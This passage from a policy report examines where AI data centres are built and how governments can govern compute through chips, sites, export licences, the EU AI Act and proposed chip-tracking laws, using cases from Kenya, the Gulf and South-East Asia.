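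An American guarantee might have reassured the lenders at less risk to Kenya's budget, although it would not have produced any customers. The previous administration's political support had brought the project to a signing ceremony before anyone had established who would pay for it. That support ended when Trump took office, and a guarantee became less likely. A White House official told Semafor in 2025 that the administration was concentrating on the Gulf and Europe, and that Africa was not on its radar.

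### A welcome without the money to build

Kenya had no moratorium on data centres, and its president wanted this one. The project stalled before building permits or environmental approvals could become an obstacle, so it reveals little about how strict Kenya's rules are in practice. But it shows that a government can stop a project without using any rule, by declining to become its customer.

The UAE welcomed a much larger campus and finished its first buildings, but its wealthy government backed the developer and could direct its own utilities to supply the power. Kenya could offer land, geothermal steam and political goodwill, which have been enough for a small data centre with private customers. But the companies also wanted state finance for a campus with more capacity than the local market needed.

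Kenya is short of money even for its own data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. Demand for cloud services there has outgrown the original design, and TechTrendsKE's *Konza’s Data Centre Was Built for the State* reports that the government has been looking for a private investor to expand the site. The government needs more computing, but it wants private investors to take the financial risk that Microsoft and G42 wanted the state to take.

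### The off-grid proposal for Mombasa

In August 2026 a Greek company, Amaco Energy Group, asked Kenyan officials to approve an AI data centre in Mombasa that would be powered by its own offshore plant burning liquefied natural gas (W.Media, *AMACO seeks approval for US$ 1.5 billion off-grid AI data center*, 2026). In September, Mwanaspoti's *Greek firm Amaco partners with US energy giant* reported that the American manufacturer GE Vernova would supply gas turbines for Amaco's power barge, a floating power station. Ireland requires large new data centres to provide generation to match their demand. Amaco is offering to do so voluntarily to avoid Kenya's grid.

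The reported price of $1.5 billion is hard to reconcile with Amaco's talk of one of the largest AI data centres in the world. At $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, that sum would build 75–150 MW, even if none of it went to the power plant. Reports also differ on what the money covers. W.Media gives $1.5 billion as the cost of the data centre, while *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres* (Wanzala, 2026) gives it as the value of the power system.

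The proposal would answer Ruto's objection, but the data centre would run on gas, which causes far more carbon emissions than Kenyan geothermal power, and its electricity would become more expensive whenever the world price of gas rose. Mwangi, in *Kenya's $1.5 billion offshore AI data centre proposal*, describes the plan as exploratory and asks how much of the value would stay in Kenya. Amaco would also need customers for the computing, in the same market where Microsoft and G42 wanted the state to guarantee demand.

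## What a data centre's location changes about control over AI

Most of the authorities that stopped or delayed these projects were protecting rivers, power grids or public budgets. Wallonia's inspectors and Ireland's grid operator could halt a data centre, but neither was trying to influence what companies do with AI. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to exert that influence. The government that hosts a site, the home government of the company that runs it and the government that licenses the chips each have some of the necessary powers. Some of the main AI laws apply regardless of where the hardware is.

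### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by 19 researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, sets out the standard argument for compute governance. It gives several reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs. Large clusters are detectable, because thousands of chips fill a big building and draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed.

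The fourth reason is that very few companies make the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print their finest features. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
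|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The low scores for a trained model explain the call for governments to act before training finishes. A finished model is a file that someone can steal or publish, and a single copy runs on too few chips for officials to detect it. Rules on how companies use models would therefore miss some of the most dangerous uses.

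Governments could use control of compute to see who is building powerful AI, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. They could also influence who gets chips, and enforce rules by cutting off a developer that breaks them. More ambitious ideas include an international chip registry and hardware that starts a large training run only if several parties agree. The 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. They warn that the same tools could expose private data or give a government too much power. They would exempt small-scale computing.

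### Smaller sites and cheaper training

Detection is easiest when the sites are huge. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023, which is few enough to watch. But much smaller sites can now train powerful models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If a Blackwell GPU sustains 10^15 operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, the 8,000 GPUs in the smaller version of Stargate UK would reach that total in

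10^25 ÷ (8,000 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days.

OpenAI planned to run models there, not train them, and training would require a fast network between the chips. Still, a monitoring scheme that covers only sites above 100 MW would miss a 16 MW site that could train such a model in two weeks.

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that put the decline between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the lower rate, five years from now it would take about 400 chips to train a model that takes 100,000 today. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips after two years. Neither rate is certain to last, but falling compute requirements are a serious problem for any rule with a fixed threshold.

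Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing the largest sites as long as extra compute keeps improving them. That helps a government that mainly worries about the leading developers. It helps less against dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as a model that can design a pathogen, because more people can afford to train such a model every year.

Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: letting the model work longer on each answer, training a small model to imitate a large one, and training the model further on selected material, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers could do all three at a site approved for inference.

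Companies might also get around the controls by splitting a training run between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs spread over several data centres from runs spread over many small clusters or home computers. In the first case, a company could place parts of one run in several countries, and no host would see the whole run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware this way to avoid registration and monitoring. It is unclear whether such methods can match ordinary training at the frontier. Companies are still paying for gigawatt campuses, which suggests that they see large advantages in keeping chips together.

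Publishing a model's weights weakens compute governance but does not end it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads a very large open model still needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3. Most users will therefore go through a cloud company, which can check who they are and keep logs. But 64 chips fit in a single Nvidia rack, so a determined group could run the model on its own hardware without being detected by satellite.

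### Territory, company and chips

"Sovereign compute" can mean three kinds of control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. A data centre is often in one country while its owner or chip supplier is from another. For example, a Microsoft site in Johor is in Malaysia, but Microsoft and the chip supplier, Nvidia, are American.

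Each kind of control gives a government different powers:

| | Host state | Operator's home state | Chip-exporting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Can send officials into the building | Can demand the company's records, but needs the host's consent to enter | Can make visits a licence condition, but needs the host's cooperation |
| Switch off | Can cut the power, seal the site or seize equipment | Can order the company to stop serving a customer | Has no direct means with today's chips |
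| Compel disclosure | Can order anyone operating there to answer | Can often reach data its companies hold abroad | Can require reports in exchange for a licence |
| Refuse new chips | Can refuse power, permits or imports | Can forbid its companies to expand | Can deny the licence |

The host country has the most direct powers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can enforce its rules more easily on equipment inside its borders, because other states may contest an order that reaches abroad. Compute governance could therefore help countries without major AI developers like those in the United States or a market as large as the EU's.

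But few countries host much of this equipment. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that six large American and Chinese cloud providers had cloud regions (clusters of data centres that customers can choose) in 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions that rented out GPUs. The UAE had three regions without any GPUs to rent, and Norway had one. Both countries now have some of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The census left out private clusters and did not count chips, but the comparison shows how quickly a country's position can change. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the Oxford team's later count of 33 countries with AI compute in public clouds, 24 of which have chips suited to training.

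A host country can also weaken its power over AI companies by using it. If Malaysia ordered a cloud company to hand over a foreign customer's model, other customers would move their work elsewhere. Threatening such an order is therefore more useful against a single offender than as a way to set rules for the whole industry.

An operator's home government can exert control over data centres beyond its own borders. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled public information on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value.

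The true American share may be higher, because projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. Leaving those out raises the American share to 75%. The data are limited because they end in 2024, include planned projects, and come from a search specifically for "sovereign" projects, which may not be typical. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as control over it, since governments can make competing claims.

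Foreign law can affect a company through its supplier, though the company may be able to seek help from its own courts. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Choosing a local operator reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites King v. OVH, in which a Canadian order required OVH, a company based in Europe, to hand over data it held there. OVH also does business in Canada, which lets Canadian courts put pressure on it. The American cloud companies and Nvidia now sell "sovereign" services that promise customers more local control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*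 finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

A country that exports AI chips has more power over them before delivery than after. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches, so the United States cannot directly turn off a rack in Abu Dhabi. It can still refuse the next shipment, which matters a great deal to a customer that replaces its chips every few years. American officials also need the host country's help to inspect chips already delivered. When Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, they went with Singaporean police (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

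American chip rules increasingly depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if it is located elsewhere. Under this requirement, which dates from November 2023, a Chinese company could not lawfully avoid needing a licence by setting up a subsidiary in Johor.

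### AI laws that follow the model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company that trains a model in Texas, runs it in Abu Dhabi and sells it in France has the same basic duties as one that does everything in France. It must document the model, publish a summary of its training material and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

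The Act also affects some data centres through its rules on models. A company whose model poses systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, with no exception for infrastructure abroad. The European Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which is worth far more than most data centres.

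Other laws work similarly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. California's law on frontier models bases developers' duties on how much compute was used in training, wherever the chips were.

These laws apply regardless of where the data centre is, so training a model in Europe does not by itself bring it under the EU's rules. If a company trained a model at Sines in Portugal and sold it only in the United States, most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply. A government that wants to oversee training on its territory needs a separate law, or conditions in the planning permission or power contract.

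Copyright is the main exception, as the Getty case in Britain showed. Japan and Singapore let companies copy protected works for commercial data analysis more freely than Britain does, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by training there. The EU tried to close this gap. The preamble to its AI Act states that companies selling models in Europe should respect European copyright wherever they trained them. But a preamble cannot create a duty on its own, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's binding text covers training outside Europe.

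Land use, grid connections, water, searches of the building and seizure of the equipment still depend on where a data centre is. So does protection from attack, as the damage to Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed.

### The dispute over frontier compute abroad

The Biden administration saw a danger in building too much AI infrastructure overseas. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it "essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". There are three main reasons for this concern.

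The first risk is that someone steals a model's weights. To run a model, an operator has to load its weights onto GPUs at the site, so each new location holds another copy and adds people with access to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it, and that a rival state could gain years of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence agency would hide a theft and the company might never notice it. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

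Sites in the United States face such attackers too, and location may make little difference to a hacker working over the internet. It matters more for bribery, physical tampering and pressure from the host's own security services. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted and under its own control could help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites research indicating that protection against the strongest states could take many years to develop. The paper suggests keeping a model's weights at a few secure sites, which may be the only way to monitor everything the model does. Limiting weights to a few sites is hard to combine with local processing in Korea, India and every other country that asks for it.

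A host could also seize the site or change sides. After the 2022 sanctions, for example, Russia kept hundreds of aircraft that foreign companies had leased to its airlines. Less drastically, a host could demand better terms once the building is finished. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", because an investor loses bargaining power once it has committed its money.

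Chips lose value faster than oil wells or aircraft, so they are less attractive to seize. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a site that has 1% of it today and adds no chips will have about 0.1% in two years. A host that wants to stay important will need new chips, which the United States can refuse to supply. This argument is weaker for model weights, which a host could copy in hours, and it assumes the host expects a long relationship.

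Rented access is the third reason and the one American politicians talk about most. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has said that China must not get around export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Michael Lawler, a Republican, makes the same argument. Megaspeed rented computing to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia.

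But this is a stronger argument for checking customers than for building at home. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have also been using Nvidia hardware in data centres in the United States, and that the Commerce Department accepted this under both Biden and Trump. An American location makes it easier for officials to investigate, but it does not stop a company from renting to a Chinese customer.

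Supporters of building abroad argue that the United States cannot build enough data centres at home. The Middle East Institute wants the UAE and Saudi approvals to become a model for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. It also argues that clear licence terms would tie these countries to American security standards as well as American chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition of democracies, which would lower the political risk, but they estimate that construction would be slower than in the UAE.

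Extra capacity helps the United States only if its companies can still use it in a crisis, and the war with Iran showed that the Gulf may be unreliable then. Licences give the United States influence only if it is willing to withhold chips. Its threat to do so is less credible if it believes David Sacks's warning that a refusal pushes countries towards Chinese suppliers. The host can also cite Huawei as an alternative supplier when American officials ask for more concessions.

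The risks depend heavily on what a site is used for. Training or running a company's most capable unreleased model exposes the weights, the training methods and customers' data, while running open models, or older ones the developer would not mind losing, exposes few secrets. Export licences could distinguish between these uses, but the public terms for the UAE limit recipients, computing power and customers, not which models may run there.

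### Do countries compete by lowering their standards?

If companies can choose between countries, governments might weaken their rules to attract them. British AI companies argued along these lines when they said that, without a copyright exception, developers would train elsewhere. There is some evidence that governments are competing in this way over the conditions for building data centres. India offered a tax holiday, South Korea plans to exempt smaller sites outside the capital region from its power assessment, and the compromise text of the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act drops a separate duty to assess effects on water.

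Singapore, Ireland, Johor and Thailand tightened their rules on data centres after the facilities put pressure on their land, water or power. Companies kept coming to Johor afterwards because it still had what they needed. Countries seem to compete hardest for data centres before they have many, and to become more selective once residents notice the drawbacks.

There is much less evidence that hosts compete by relaxing AI safety conditions. Hardly any had attached such conditions to data centres, so they had few to relax. The main AI laws also give companies little reason to move their hardware, since a model sold in Europe must meet European rules wherever it runs. The political scientist David Vogel described a similar effect in other industries, where exporters met the standards of large, strict markets and sometimes came to support adopting them at home.

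Security standards are a greater concern, because the exporting government sets many of them and has its own reasons to relax them. The United States exempted the UAE's listed companies from licences partly in return for investment and help in a war. South Korea's proposal to let foreign companies manage government clouds from abroad followed trade friction with Washington. In both cases the pressure came from diplomacy rather than from another country offering laxer rules to attract the same data centre.

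### Proposals for common conditions

One way to prevent such competition is to apply the same conditions to large sites everywhere. The Biden administration's diffusion rule came closest. JD Supra notes that it included baseline security obligations for operators with a standing authorisation to receive chips, some of which were due to take effect in January 2026. But BIS never enforced the rule. The current proposals are narrower, and most concern China:

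| Measure | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's remote-access rule | Licences for sites that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Lawler's remote-access bill | Export controls that cover renting as well as shipping | Passed by the House of Representatives |
| Cloud Security Act | Nothing compulsory; cloud companies could report suspected misuse | Introduced in June |
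| Chip Security Act | A way to check whether exported chips have been diverted | Chip-tracking measure included in the annual defence bill |
| International chip registry | A shared record of who holds AI chips | Research proposal |

The November rule is the only one of these in force, and it does more than ban certain customers. Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to ABC News. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt from the rule's chip licences only if monthly reports are filed. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or further licence requirements. The rule sets no general security standard and exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies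 use.

The Chip Security Act would let officials check where chips are after delivery. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting sites, asking companies to vouch for their chips, and having the chips respond to a signal. In the third method, a server at a known location sends a coded message that only the right chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

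distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of that server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly could be in Johor but not in mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away, so the harder problem is protecting the secret key that identifies the chip. This timing check also does not identify who is renting the chip.

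The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Timing a signal is simple in principle, so the industry's objection is more plausible on cost and security than on basic feasibility.

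The inspection option may be too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March version called for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and let it choose which methods to accept.

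On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes chip tracking and gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access. BIS already has such a rule, but a law would make it harder for a future administration to drop it, as Trump's did with the diffusion rule. The House could vote within days, but the bill would still need to pass the Senate.

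Even if it becomes law, this would be an American condition on American chips, not an agreement between countries. Countries negotiating an agreement would first have to settle which sites it covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s without choosing one. A low threshold would mean inspecting many ordinary businesses, while a high one would leave smaller training runs uninspected, and these are becoming more powerful every year. BIS's remote-access rule applies from about 760 H100s, but only if the customers are from China or another embargoed country.
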